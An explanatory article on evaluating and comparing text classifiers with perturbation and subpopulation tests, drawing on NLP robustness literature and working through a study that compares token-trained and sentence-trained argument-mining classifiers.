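# Comparing the robustness of two text classifiers with perturbation and subpopulation tests

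## What perturbation and subpopulation tests are, and where they come from

A text classifier is a program that gives each piece of text one label from a fixed list. Spam filters are text classifiers, and so are systems that mark film reviews as positive or negative. Most classifiers learn from examples that people have labelled. The label that human annotators treat as correct is called the gold label. Developers keep some of the examples out of training and use them afterwards to test the classifier. Its held-out accuracy is the share of these test examples to which it gives the gold label.

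Perturbation tests and subpopulation tests are two ways to evaluate a classifier beyond its overall held-out accuracy. In a perturbation test, the tester edits the test examples in a controlled way and records how the classifier's answers change. In a subpopulation test, the tester leaves the text unchanged and scores the classifier on a chosen group of existing examples, also called a slice, such as the short ones or those on a certain topic. Both are particularly useful for comparing two classifiers, because two classifiers can have nearly the same held-out accuracy and still make errors on different inputs.

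In *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018) tested six systems on a task in which the classifier reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Two of the systems, NB and CH, scored 74.2% and 73.7% on ordinary held-out examples. When the second sentence contained a small spelling mistake, NB scored 51.1% and CH 68.3%, so the gap between them grew from half a point to about 17 points. CH represents words partly by their letters, which probably explains why the misspellings lowered its score so little. The comparison is somewhat biased against NB, because the team decided what to test by studying a sample of NB's mistakes. Both systems date from 2017, but studies from 2025 and 2026 still report the underlying problem.

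### Why held-out accuracy can mislead

Developers usually split one collection of labelled text at random into a training part and a test part, so both parts share any oddities in the collection. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, call these oddities systematic gaps and cite an example from a widely used collection of sentence pairs. The words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never appear there in pairs where the second sentence follows from the first, though they often appear in contradictions. This pattern is an accident of how people wrote the pairs and has nothing to do with logic, but a classifier that learns it in training will earn points for it in the test.

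A rule of that sort is a shortcut, meaning that it works on the standard test but fails when conditions change. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives a toy example in which a small neural network was trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always in the top right or bottom left corner, and the moons were in the other two. At least three rules solve this problem, based on shape, the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or location. The held-out pictures followed the same pattern, so all three rules would do well on them. The network had learned to use location, and once location no longer predicted the answer, it did no better than guessing.

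Suppose one classifier uses shape and another uses location. A held-out test can't distinguish them, however large it is, because every new picture from the same source has the same pattern. Only pictures that break the pattern can tell the two classifiers apart. Someone also has to decide that shape was the intended rule, and Geirhos and colleagues admit that this decision depends on who is judging.

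A further difficulty arises even when the data is collected well. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many different classifiers with equally good held-out scores. They repeated training with the same data and design, varying only arbitrary choices such as the random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training. In every field they tried, from medical imaging to language, the resulting models matched on held-out data but differed on harder tests. This is a reason to look beyond held-out accuracy when comparing classifiers, and also to distrust a gap between one copy of method A and one copy of method B, since the seed alone might have produced it.

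### Robustness to what

People often call a classifier "robust" without saying against what. The word needs a complement. Wang, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models*, give a definition general enough to cover most uses. Write D for the kind of examples the classifier learned from and D′ for some other kind. Robustness is then accuracy on D′: the probability that f(x′) = y′, where x′ is an example from D′, y′ is its gold label and f(x′) is the classifier's answer. D′ might consist of edited examples, of text from another source, or of one slice of the ordinary test set. Until the tester says which, the number has no meaning. (Accuracy itself has critics. *Rethinking Robustness in Machine Learning*, for instance, argues that its use as a robustness measure lacks a theoretical justification. It is still what most evaluators use.)

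NB and CH show why a claim of robustness should say what the model is robust to. Naik and colleagues also made a test by replacing a word with its opposite, so that "I love the Cinderella story" was paired with "I hate the Cinderella story". NB scored 15.1% on this test and CH 11.6%. Both scores are well below the 33% expected from blind guessing, but NB did better here, whereas CH did better on misspellings. These results therefore support the claim that CH copes better with misspellings than NB, but not the claim that CH is more robust overall. Robustness to artificial changes also may not carry over to natural ones. Wang and colleagues point to research on image classifiers in which it brought little or no robustness to natural changes.

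We can define the main terms with an invented film review. The original reads "A dull script, but I loved every minute", and its gold label is positive.

- A label-preserving edit should leave the correct answer as it was: "A dull screenplay, but I loved every minute." A robust classifier goes on answering "positive".
- A label-changing edit should change the correct answer: "A dull script, and I hated every minute." Now a robust classifier has to switch to "negative".
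- A subpopulation could be all the reviews in the test set that contain the word "but". Nobody edits anything; the question is whether the classifier does worse on these reviews than on the rest.

The two kinds of edit catch different faults. A classifier that always answered "positive" would pass the label-preserving test on this review, and only the label-changing edit would expose it. A classifier that reacts too readily to single words might fail the label-preserving test when "script" is replaced with "screenplay". Wang and colleagues therefore regard the two as complementary and recommend both.

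The before-set is the unedited examples, and the after-set is the same examples with the edit. A classifier's drop is its accuracy on the before-set minus its accuracy on the after-set. In one of their tests, Naik and colleagues added "and false is not true" to the end of the second sentence in each pair, which doesn't change the logical relation between the two sentences. NB's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 39.5%, a drop of 34.7 points, and CH's fell from 73.7% to 52.4%, a drop of 21.3 points. The difference between the drops is 13.4 points, which is usually the figure people want when they compare two classifiers.

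A drop is an average, so it can hide changes in individual answers. If an edit makes ten correct answers wrong and ten wrong answers correct, the drop is zero. For this reason, D'Amour and colleagues treat contrastive evaluations separately. These match each example with its edited version and compare the answers pair by pair. A flip is a change of answer within a pair.

### Why these are not adversarial attacks

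Adversarial attacks are easy to confuse with perturbation tests because they also edit text and make classifiers fail, but the procedure is different. *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (Belinkov and Glass, 2018) describes an attack as a search for the input nearest to the original that a given model labels differently. With text, the attacker may try one misspelling or synonym after another, checking the model's output each time, until the label changes.

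Searching for a classifier's weak points makes sense for security, because a spammer who wants to get past a filter will do the same, and the filter's owner should try it first. But it is a poor way to compare two classifiers. Examples found by searching for classifier A's weak points are hard for A by construction, and there is no reason to expect them to be equally hard for B. In a perturbation test, the tester chooses the edit in advance and gives both classifiers the same edited examples, regardless of how either one answers.

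Gardner and colleagues call adversarial examples "almost the methodological opposite" of their own label-changing edits, and they kept models out of the editing process so that the edits would not reflect the quirks of any particular model. The distinction is less sharp in practice. Naik and colleagues applied the same edits to all six systems, as a perturbation test requires, but they had based the edits on NB's errors.

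### From test suites to Robustness Gym

Testing language systems on purpose-built examples is older than the classifiers now tested this way. In 1987 Flickinger and colleagues published a test suite of about 3,000 English items, associated with Hewlett-Packard. A larger European project followed from December 1993 to March 1996, and *TSNLP*, by Lehmann, Oepen and colleagues, reports some 5,000 items each for English, French and German. The systems tested were parsers and grammar checkers. Each item varied a single grammatical phenomenon and kept the rest of the sentence the same.

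The TSNLP team's methods resemble today's perturbation and subpopulation tests. The team made grammatical items ungrammatical by replacing, adding, deleting or reordering words, so "He saw the boy" became "He the boy saw". These were in effect label-changing edits, with "grammatical" and "ungrammatical" as the labels. *Framework and Resources for Natural Language Parser Evaluation* (2007) describes how evaluators also broke the results down by group, with separate percentages for well-formed and ill-formed items. Such breakdowns helped diagnose weaknesses that an overall score would have obscured. When one of the project's partners ran a commercial French grammar checker on the suite, the checker handled agreement well but failed on complementation, that is, on which objects and clauses a word requires.

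The method then went out of fashion for a couple of decades, according to Belinkov and Glass, who speculate that large-scale scoring of statistical systems displaced it. It came back when neural networks began to get high scores that nobody could fully explain.

The 2018 tests by Naik and colleagues belong to this revival, and according to *Beyond Leaderboards* (2020), a survey of such methods, they introduced the term "stress test" to research on language inference. The team sorted their tests into three classes: competence (handling numbers and opposites), distraction (ignoring irrelevant words) and noise (coping with the spelling mistakes). Unlike the suites of the 1990s, these tests were generated automatically, and simple rules produced 7,596 sentence pairs for the numerical test alone. Two manual approaches followed in 2020. With CheckList, testers write examples from templates. For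 contrast sets, experts make small edits to a single test example, most of which change the correct label.

By then there were many tools, and most of them supported only one or two ways of testing. Goel, Rajani and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness Gym*, brought the approaches together in one piece of software and sorted them into four kinds. Their illustrations all come from a collection of film reviews:

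- Subpopulations: score the model on reviews of fewer than 50 words.
- Transformations: replace words with synonyms and see whether the model still responds correctly. These are perturbations under another name.
- Attacks: find that adding "aaaabbbb" to the end of a review makes the model answer wrongly.
- Evaluation sets: use another existing dataset, or write new reviews, for instance in the style of a newspaper columnist.

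The four kinds of test require very different amounts of work. Subpopulation tests require little because the tester can reuse the model's existing predictions. Attacks can take enormous amounts of computation, and new evaluation sets take human labour.

Goel and colleagues tried the software on a commercial sentiment classifier at Salesforce in a three-hour session. The developers were mainly worried about bias, so they started with reviews and messages containing words for identity groups, and found no problems. But performance fell by up to 18% on some topics, and typing errors and paraphrases lowered it by 6%. They tested 172 subpopulations and found marked falls on 12. The 12 should not be given too much weight, because some of 172 groups will score low by chance. It is perhaps more telling that the problems were in areas the developers had not been checking.

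### The steps of a comparison

In *Perturbations and Subpopulations for Testing Robustness in Token-Based Argument Unit Recognition*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2022) adopted two of these kinds of test, subpopulations and perturbations, to compare two ways of training a classifier to detect arguments in text. Token-trained classifiers learn a label for each word, while sentence-trained classifiers learn one label for each sentence. A comparison like this has six steps.

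1. Predict a difference. Kamp and colleagues expected the token-trained classifiers to be more robust, because their training shows them which part of a sentence carries the argument. A prediction of this kind tells the tester what to edit. It also makes it harder to pick out a flattering result afterwards.
2. Build the tests. The edit or the group has to bear on the prediction, and the before-set and after-set should differ in nothing else.
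3. Check the labels. An edit can change the correct answer when it shouldn't, or fail to change it when it should. When Naik and colleagues had people check 100 of their automatically made pairs of opposites, at least two of the three annotators confirmed the intended label for only 86% of them. Kamp and colleagues checked their examples by hand.
4. Score both classifiers, on the same examples and by the same measure.
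5. Estimate the uncertainty. Some of any difference comes from which examples happened to be in the test, and some from the random seed. Kamp and colleagues trained each kind of classifier five times for the second reason.
6. Interpret the result. This is harder than it sounds, because an edit can do damage for a reason the tester did not have in mind. Naik and colleagues added "and false is not true" to see whether the word "not" would push systems towards answering "contradiction". Accuracy collapsed, but wrong answers of "contradiction" did not become more common. The systems answered "neither" too often instead, and the likelier culprit was the mere presence of extra words that the two sentences did not share.

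## One comparison from start to finish: two ways of training an argument classifier

The study by Kamp and colleagues is about argument mining, the automatic search for arguments in text. Suppose a developer wants to collect arguments for and against school uniforms from the web and needs a classifier that finds sentences containing an argument. Annotators can label each training sentence as containing an argument or not, or they can mark the exact words that make up the argument. Marking words is harder, and the developer only needs a label for the whole sentence. Kamp and colleagues asked whether the extra detail still makes the classifier more robust.

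### The task and the data

The data and the suspicion that word-by-word training helps both come from an earlier paper, *Fine-Grained Argument Unit Recognition and Classification* (Trautmann, Daxenberger and colleagues, 2019). The dataset, AURC-8, contains 8,000 English sentences from a 2016 crawl of the web, with 1,000 on each of eight topics: abortion, cloning, marijuana legalization, the minimum wage, nuclear energy, the death penalty, gun control and school uniforms.

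The team told annotators to count as an argument any words that complete a sentence such as "The death penalty should be opposed, because ...". By this rule, "It does not deter crime and it is extremely expensive to administer" contains two arguments against the death penalty, and the "and" between them belongs to neither. The rule raised agreement between three trained annotators from 0.51 to 0.61, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Crowd workers then labelled the full collection.

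Every word in AURC-8 therefore has a gold label of pro, con or non-argumentative. Of the 8,000 sentences, 4,500 contain at least one argument and 3,500 contain none. (Kamp and colleagues swap these two totals, but their breakdown of the argumentative sentences adds up to 4,500.) About 30% of the words in the argumentative sentences are not part of any argument, but a single label for the whole sentence covers them too.

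Trautmann and colleagues first ran an existing argument classifier over their candidate sentences and discarded everything it scored below 0.5. The 3,500 sentences without an argument had all scored at least 0.5, so they are probably harder to classify than non-argumentative sentences from an ordinary web page.

The data can be split in two ways. In the same-topic split, the classifier is trained and tested on the same six topics. In the cross-topic split, it is trained on 4,000 sentences about the first five topics, tuned on 800 about the death penalty, and tested on 2,000 about gun control and school uniforms. Kamp and colleagues used only the cross-topic split for their robustness tests because they wanted to know what the classifiers had learned about arguments in general. Topic words like "reactor" and "cloned" give a classifier little help with sentences about school uniforms. Even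 so, the test sentences come from the same crawl and annotation project as the training sentences. Feger, in a dissertation on arguments in Twitter conversations, notes that most argument systems have only been validated on the datasets they were designed for.

### Three classifiers and a rule for comparing them

All three classifiers start from BERT-large, a language model from 2018, small by today's standards, that had already learned general patterns of English from a large body of text. Kamp and colleagues trained it further on AURC-8 to get a sentence-trained classifier, a token-trained classifier (a token is a word or a punctuation mark) and a second token-trained classifier with a final conditional random field (CRF) layer. The CRF layer scores the labels of the whole sentence together, so each label depends partly on its neighbours. Trautmann and colleagues found that without this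 layer, the system sometimes split an argument into pieces of one or two words.

The two token-trained systems may differ in more than the CRF layer. In the original experiments, BERT received the topic as an extra input, except in the token-trained version with a CRF. Kamp and colleagues adapted the original code, so their systems may differ in the same way.

A classifier that labels words and one that labels sentences don't answer the same question, so the comparison needs a rule that turns word labels into a sentence label:

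1. If no word is pro or con, the sentence is non-argumentative.
2. If some words are pro and none are con, the sentence is pro. If some are con and none are pro, it is con.
3. If both occur, the label with more words wins, and a tie is settled at random.

Kamp and colleagues applied the rule to the annotators' labels to get training data for the sentence-trained classifier, and to the token-trained classifiers' predictions to score those classifiers on sentences. In the robustness tests, they ignored the difference between pro and con and considered only whether a sentence contains an argument. A sentence then counts as argumentative if at least one of its words does, even if a token-trained classifier marks only one word out of thirty.

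For each classifier, they reported the mean of the five training runs and the standard deviation, which measures how far the runs spread around the mean.

### The earlier claim

Trautmann and colleagues had argued that token-trained classifiers are more robust to text with missing or wrong sentence boundaries. To test this, they joined all the sentences on a topic into one long document and moved a 45-token window through it, one token at a time. Most windows contained parts of several sentences. They compared their best token-trained system, the one with the CRF layer, with their best sentence-trained system.

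They scored both with F1, which combines two things for each label: how often the classifier is right when it uses the label, and how many of the true cases it finds. F1 runs from 0 to 1. Token F1 counts words and sentence F1 counts sentences, each averaged over the three labels. Segment F1 counts the arguments that the classifier located, with an overlap of more than half. These are the scores on the cross-topic test set, first for ordinary sentences and then for text without boundaries:

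| Measure | Token-trained with CRF | Sentence-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Token F1 | 0.620 → 0.562 | 0.544 → 0.452 |
| Segment F1 | 0.649 → 0.538 | 0.473 → 0.154 |
| Sentence F1 | 0.610 → 0.449 | 0.602 → 0.473 |

The sentence-trained system's segment F1 collapsed because it assigns the same label to all 45 tokens in a window, even when an argument ends halfway through. This supports the claim that token-trained systems are better at *locating* arguments in badly divided text. But on sentence F1, shown in the last row, the token-trained system lost more (0.161 against 0.129) and finished lower. Kamp and colleagues summarize the earlier work as suggesting that token-level training is more robust "for classifying sentences", but the evidence for that was weak.

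### Reproducing the scores

Kamp and colleagues repeated the original experiments before building new tests. The table gives the original test score (a mean of three runs), then theirs, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Split and classifier | Token F1: original → reproduced | Sentence F1: original → reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Same-topic, token-trained | 0.683 → 0.698 (0.003) | 0.709 → 0.708 (0.004) |
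| Same-topic, token-trained with CRF | 0.696 → 0.696 (0.003) | 0.711 → 0.711 (0.006) |
| Same-topic, sentence-trained | 0.627 → 0.614 (0.008) | 0.715 → 0.713 (0.012) |
| Cross-topic, token-trained | 0.596 → 0.587 (0.008) | 0.598 → 0.604 (0.009) |
| Cross-topic, token-trained with CRF | 0.620 → 0.578 (0.008) | 0.610 → 0.609 (0.007) |
| Cross-topic, sentence-trained | 0.544 → 0.529 (0.011) | 0.602 → 0.566 (0.017) |

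They counted an original score as reproduced if it was within two standard deviations of their own mean, which was true of nine of the twelve scores. They did not find the benefit from the CRF layer that Trautmann and colleagues had reported.

The failure that matters most for the robustness tests is in the bottom right corner. The reproduced sentence-trained classifier scored 0.566 on new topics, compared with 0.602 for the original. The three systems were within about one point of each other on this measure in the original experiments, but in the reproduction the sentence-trained one was already about four points behind on unedited sentences.

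One possible cause is the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model. Trautmann and colleagues used 0.00004 for this classifier, while Kamp and colleagues used 0.00001 for all of theirs. The same-topic score barely changed, so the lower rate would have to hurt performance only on unfamiliar topics. In the original experiments, a sentence-trained system with a CRF layer, trained at the lower rate, scored 0.725 on familiar topics but only 0.573 on new ones, which hints at such an effect. This explanation is still a guess, because the CRF layer could also have caused that gap, and Kamp and colleagues used a slightly cleaner version of the data.

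### Why the token-trained classifiers should be more robust

The prediction comes from what each classifier learns during training. When a sentence begins "He thinks that" and goes on to give an argument, the word-level labels mark "He thinks that" as non-argumentative and the words after it as the argument. The sentence-level label covers the whole sentence and doesn't separate the two. If phrases like this mostly occur in argumentative sentences, a sentence-trained classifier can learn to treat them as a sign of an argument. Niven and Kao had already shown in 2019 that models of this type tend to attach labels to cue words and learn little about the reasoning.

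Kamp and colleagues expected that adding, replacing or removing part of a sentence would hurt the sentence-trained classifier more than the token-trained one. A token-trained classifier could also learn that an argument usually follows "He thinks that", but it is more likely to detect when no argument follows.

### Three perturbation tests

The team built one test for each kind of change. About half the sentences are about gun control and the rest are about school uniforms. The team edited whole stretches of a sentence, whether argumentative or not, whereas most perturbation tests change single words or phrases.

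**T1 replaces the argument after an announcing phrase.** The before-set contains 200 announcing phrases, each followed by its original argument, so the gold label is "argument". For the after-set, the team kept each phrase but wrote a new ending that contains no argument, for example "Pro-abortion politicians think that the debate has become very delicate". This changes the gold label to "no argument", so T1 is a label-changing test. A classifier that relies on "think that" will still predict "argument".

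**T2 adds a non-argumentative sentence.** The before-set contains 100 arguments that can stand alone, such as "Uniforms force conformity". For the after-set, the team attached an unrelated sentence on the same topic with the words "and besides,". The example becomes "Uniforms force conformity, and besides, it's a great service for parents", followed by a remark about picking up good things cheaply. The argument is still there, so the gold label remains "argument". Kamp and colleagues thought that the added words might push the sentence-trained classifier towards "no argument". (Their example is a little awkward. Out of its context, the added sentence reads rather like an argument for uniforms.)

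**T3 removes the non-argumentative context.** The before-set contains 200 pairs, each made up of an argument and a non-argumentative stretch of text, with the argument first in half of them. The after-set contains only the arguments. For example, this edit would turn "It has been argued that uniforms force conformity" into "Uniforms force conformity". The gold label is "argument" in both sets, so a classifier that depended on the opening words should do worse on the after-set.

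The results below show accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation over five runs in brackets. The drop is in percentage points, and the relative drop is the drop as a share of the accuracy on the before-set. A minus sign means that the classifier improved.

| Test | Classifier | Before-set | After-set | Drop | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | Token-trained | 87.5 (1.8) | 83.2 (3.3) | 4.3 | 4.8% |
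| T1 | Token-trained with CRF | 87.8 (2.1) | 85.6 (2.4) | 2.2 | 2.5% |
| T1 | Sentence-trained | 83.5 (3.4) | 80.8 (5.3) | 2.7 | 3.2% |
| T2 | Token-trained | 76.0 (3.5) | 83.0 (3.7) | −7.0 | −9.2% |
| T2 | Token-trained with CRF | 79.0 (1.5) | 76.0 (2.8) | 3.0 | 3.8% |
| T2 | Sentence-trained | 63.8 (5.9) | 64.0 (6.4) | −0.2 | −0.3% |
| T3 | Token-trained | 76.0 (2.2) | 68.3 (3.7) | 7.7 | 10.1% |
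| T3 | Token-trained with CRF | 74.0 (3.6) | 67.2 (2.3) | 6.8 | 9.2% |
| T3 | Sentence-trained | 65.2 (4.7) | 57.6 (3.4) | 7.6 | 11.7% |

Kamp and colleagues base their conclusions mainly on the CRF version. Its scores dropped less than the sentence-trained classifier's on T1 and T3, both in points and in relative terms, and they conclude that the CRF layer seems to improve robustness even though it does not raise the ordinary scores. The plain token-trained classifier fits the prediction less well, because its scores dropped more than the sentence-trained classifier's on T1. On T3 the two drops were practically equal in points, and the token-trained classifier's was smaller only in relative terms. Their general conclusion, that replacing the argument or removing its context hurts sentence-trained models more, therefore holds for only one of the two token-trained systems on T1.

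On T2, the sentence-trained classifier hardly changed, although the extra words were supposed to distract it. The plain token-trained classifier *gained* seven points, even though Kamp and colleagues had designed every after-set to make the task harder. They suggest that the words "and besides," caused the gain. In the AURC-8 training sentences, annotators often included this connector in the argument. A token-trained classifier could have learned to mark the connector, and under the conversion rule one marked word is enough to make the whole sentence an argument. If so, some of its new correct answers came from the connector that the testers had added. Kamp and colleagues acknowledge that this could be a general weakness of token-trained models.

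### Three subpopulation tests

The remaining tests, T4 to T6, use the mixed sentences in the test set, which contain both an argument and some non-argumentative words. The gold label is always "argument".

To score a group such as the sentences with few argumentative words, a tester needs a cut-off. Kamp and colleagues avoided one by giving each sentence a number and asking whether the number goes together with correct answers:

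- **T4** uses similarity to the training data. For each test sentence, they looked for the most similar training sentence. If it contained an argument too, the test sentence went into T4 along with its similarity score.
- **T5** does the same with training sentences that contain no argument. A close resemblance to one of these might mislead a classifier.
- **T6** uses the share of words in the sentence that belong to an argument.

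The measure is the point-biserial correlation, an ordinary correlation for the case where one of the two variables has only two values, here correct and incorrect. Let M₁ be the average of the number over the sentences that the classifier got right, M₀ the average over those it got wrong, s the standard deviation over all of them, and p the share it got right. Then

r = ((M₁ − M₀) / s) × √(p(1 − p)).

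Suppose a classifier gets 75% of the sentences right. On average, 70% of the words in those sentences belong to an argument, compared with 60% in the others, and the standard deviation is 20 points. Then the correlation is r = (10/20) × √(0.75 × 0.25), or about 0.22. A correlation of 0 would mean that both groups had the same average share of argumentative words.

Kamp and colleagues expected stronger correlations for the sentence-trained classifier, since it has only the sentence as a whole to go on. They got these, again with standard deviations in brackets:

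| Classifier | T4 | T5 | T6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-trained | −0.068 (0.031) | 0.027 (0.009) | 0.028 (0.023) |
| Token-trained with CRF | −0.031 (0.016) | 0.013 (0.029) | 0.046 (0.010) |
| Sentence-trained | −0.014 (0.034) | −0.037 (0.044) | 0.042 (0.037) |

All nine correlations are close to zero. With the invented figures above, a correlation of 0.04 would correspond to a gap of only about two percentage points between the sentences a classifier gets right and those it gets wrong. The strongest correlation in the table is for a token-trained classifier, and its sign is unexpected, since close resemblance to an argumentative training sentence went with slightly more errors. The authors say they could not confirm their hypothesis.

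This might mean that the classifiers don't differ in these respects, or that the measure is too crude to show a difference. For T4 and T5, the team represented each sentence by the average of its word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent word meanings. This average ignores word order, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" get the same representation. The team proposes trying vectors made for whole sentences, and counting similar training sentences instead of using only the closest one.

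### Why the abstract still claims a subpopulation difference

According to the abstract, token-trained models are generally more robust "both on manually perturbed examples and on specific subpopulations of the data". T4, T5 and T6 do not support the claim about subpopulations, and the paper's own introduction reports no clear difference on these tests.

The claim refers to different groups of sentences. Kamp and colleagues also count the sets they built for T1 to T3 as subpopulations, because each contains one kind of sentence, such as arguments standing alone. Both token-trained classifiers had higher accuracy than the sentence-trained one on all six sets, by margins from 2.4 points (the plain version on the T1 after-set) to 19 points (the same version on the T2 after-set). These margins are mostly much larger than any difference between the drops, but they reflect how well the classifiers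 handle a kind of sentence, not how much an edit changed their accuracy.

The authors suggest that the token-trained classifiers lead consistently because the tests contain no purely non-argumentative sentences. They think the sentence-trained classifier may be stronger on those, since the overall sentence F1 scores are comparable. Neither premise quite holds. The T1 after-set consists entirely of non-argumentative sentences, though artificial ones, and the token-trained classifiers led there too. In the cross-topic reproduction, the sentence-trained classifier scored about four points lower on sentence F1.

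Kamp later presented the study as the first of five in a doctoral thesis, *Interpreting the Methods that Interpret Language Models* (September 2026), and described it as an investigation of model bias.

### Questions the tables raise

On T3, the plain token-trained classifier lost slightly more points than the sentence-trained one but less in relative terms, and it was still 10.7 points more accurate after the edit. Someone could therefore have reported either classifier as the more robust, depending on which measure they had picked in advance.

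It is also unclear how much of this is due to chance. On T1, the CRF version beats the sentence-trained classifier by half a point, which is one sentence out of 200. The choice of examples also seems to matter a good deal. The T2 before-set and the T3 after-set both contain standalone arguments on the same two topics, yet each classifier's accuracy differs by 6 to 12 points between them.

The token-trained classifiers may be ahead because token-level training taught them where arguments begin and end, as predicted. But the sentence-trained classifier was already weaker on new topics, perhaps because of its learning rate. The gold label is also "argument" in five of the six sets, so a classifier that was more likely to give that answer would score higher on all five. It is unclear whether the token-trained classifiers would still be ahead if both kinds had done equally well on new topics and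 been equally likely to answer "argument".

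## Writing perturbed examples by hand

The words "and besides," in T2 may have helped a classifier they were supposed to mislead. Such problems arise in writing the edited sentences, and careful scoring can't remove them. Editing by hand is slow, but it lets the writer control exactly what changes.

### From a prediction to a pair of examples

The tester starts by predicting something that one classifier may rely on and the other may not. Suppose classifiers A and B both label film reviews as positive or negative. A was trained on reviews from a website where people who disliked a film often wrote "unfortunately", and B was trained on reviews where the word is rare. The tester predicts that A treats "unfortunately" as a sign of a negative review, even when the word has nothing to do with the film.

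The edit should add the word and leave the opinion of the film alone:

- Before: "The cinema was full, but the film was a delight."
- After: "Unfortunately, the cinema was full, but the film was a delight."

Both versions have the gold label "positive". If A switches to "negative" and B doesn't, the result fits the prediction. But A might react in the same way to any extra word at the start of a sentence. A control edit checks for this. It has the same length and position as the real edit but leaves out the suspected cue:

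- Control: "Yesterday, the cinema was full, but the film was a delight."

Suppose adding "unfortunately" lowers A's accuracy by 12 points and B's by 4, so that A looks 8 points worse. If adding "yesterday" lowers A's accuracy by 10 points and B's by 2, the suspected cue accounts for only 2 points of each classifier's drop. The prediction was wrong, and A's weakness is that added words in general lower its accuracy more than B's.

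Controls matter because almost any edit changes some answers. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) added random web addresses and user names to tweets about airlines. These additions should not affect a sentiment classifier, but they changed between 7.4% and 24.8% of the answers, depending on the system.

The tester should also make the same edit to negative reviews. The word "unfortunately" pushes A towards the correct answer on those reviews, so A's accuracy should rise or at least not fall. A clumsy edit would probably lower accuracy on both kinds of review, so a fall on positive reviews and a rise on negative ones is much better evidence for the prediction than a fall on positive reviews alone.

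### CheckList: a grid of things to test

A tester with no particular suspicion needs some other way to decide what to edit. Ribeiro and colleagues designed CheckList for this purpose, borrowing from software engineers who test a program by its outputs without looking at its code. The tester draws a grid. Each row is a capability, such as handling negation, typing errors, names or the order of events, and the team suggests ten to start with. The columns are three types of test:

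- A **minimum functionality test** is a set of simple new examples with gold labels, all aimed at one behaviour. For example, a sentiment classifier should label "I didn't love the food" as negative.
- An **invariance test** applies a label-preserving edit to existing text, and the answer should stay the same. Replacing one place name with another in a tweet should not affect its sentiment.
- A **directional expectation test** applies an edit that should move the answer in a known direction, or at least not in the opposite one. Adding "You are lame." to a tweet addressed to an airline should not make its sentiment more positive.

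Google's commercial sentiment system failed 76.4% of the cases in the negation test, 20.8% in the place-name test and 34.6% in the test with the added insult. The team tested it in November 2019, so these figures describe the system as it was then.

Invariance tests don't need gold labels, because they only compare a classifier's answers to two versions of a text. This saves labeling work, but a classifier that gives the same wrong answer both times will pass. The failure rate on these tests therefore doesn't measure the drop in accuracy.

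Two of the classifiers in the paper show how much such tests can add to a comparison. The team trained BERT and a similar model, RoBERTa, to decide whether two questions from the website Quora ask the same thing. Their accuracies on ordinary examples were 91.1% and 91.3%. In each test below, the correct answer is that the questions differ:

| Difference between the two questions | BERT: failure rate | RoBERTa: failure rate |
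|---|---|---|
| Life "before becoming" or "after becoming" an agent | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Eating "before 10pm" or "after 10pm" | 98.0% | 34.4% |
| Whether someone "is" or "used to be" an advisor | 61.8% | 96.8% |

A general bias towards one answer can't explain these results, because RoBERTa does better on the first two tests and worse on the third. The figures of 100% and 0% also show a weakness of the method. CheckList users often write a template and fill its gaps from word lists, and a classifier may treat all the resulting sentences alike. The tester may then learn little more from hundreds of these sentences than from one.

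A test also has to use labels that both classifiers have learned. The team had trained its versions of BERT and RoBERTa only on positive and negative film reviews, so it counted middling probabilities as "neutral". These versions failed 94.6% and 81.8% of a set of plainly neutral sentences, far more than the commercial systems did.

Ribeiro and colleagues also tried CheckList with the Microsoft team responsible for a commercial sentiment system. In a session of about five hours, the team thought up roughly 30 tests and had time to run about 20. They found many bugs they had not known about, although they already tested the system extensively.

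The second study was more controlled. Eighteen people with some experience in language processing had two hours to test the BERT question classifier. A third of them got no help, a third got the list of capabilities, and a third got the list plus the template software. These are the averages per person:

| | No help | Capabilities | Capabilities and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
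| Cases per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198.0 |
| Capabilities covered | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Bugs worth fixing | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

Most of the increase in bugs found came from the list of capabilities, a free page of suggestions. The templates mainly increased the number of test cases. With only six people in each group, the difference between 5.5 and 6.2 bugs means little. Participants rated the severity of the bugs they found themselves, but someone who had written no tests rated them again and got nearly the same totals.

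### Contrast sets

CheckList's minimum functionality tests consist of new sentences, whereas contrast sets start from examples in the held-out test set. Gardner and colleagues define the contrast set C(x) of a test example x as a sample of examples x′, with their gold labels y′, for which d(x, x′) < ε, where d is a distance between texts and ε is a small number. The writer usually chooses edits that change the gold label. Nobody has a satisfactory formula for d, so an expert judges what counts as a small edit.

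One of their examples uses the sentence "School uniforms emphasize the socio-economic divisions they are supposed to eliminate", which a classifier has to label as for or against a claim. The sentence is against the claim that uniforms should be worn at school, but it is for the claim if the writer changes "worn" to "banned". A classifier that ignores the claim will give the same label in both cases, so one of its labels will be wrong.

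The experts first list the phenomena that the dataset should cover, then sample examples from the held-out test set and edit them according to the list. The edits change the correct answer but are small enough to leave most of the accidental patterns in the original intact, so a classifier that relies on those patterns gets the edited version wrong.

Gardner and colleagues score a classifier by its consistency, the share of contrast sets in which it answers every example correctly, including the original. If each set pairs an original with one edited version that has the opposite label, a classifier that always answers "positive" has an accuracy of 50% but a consistency of zero. A classifier that guesses by coin flip would have a consistency of 25% on these pairs, but less than 2% on sets with five edited versions per original, so consistency scores are only comparable when the sets are of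 similar size.

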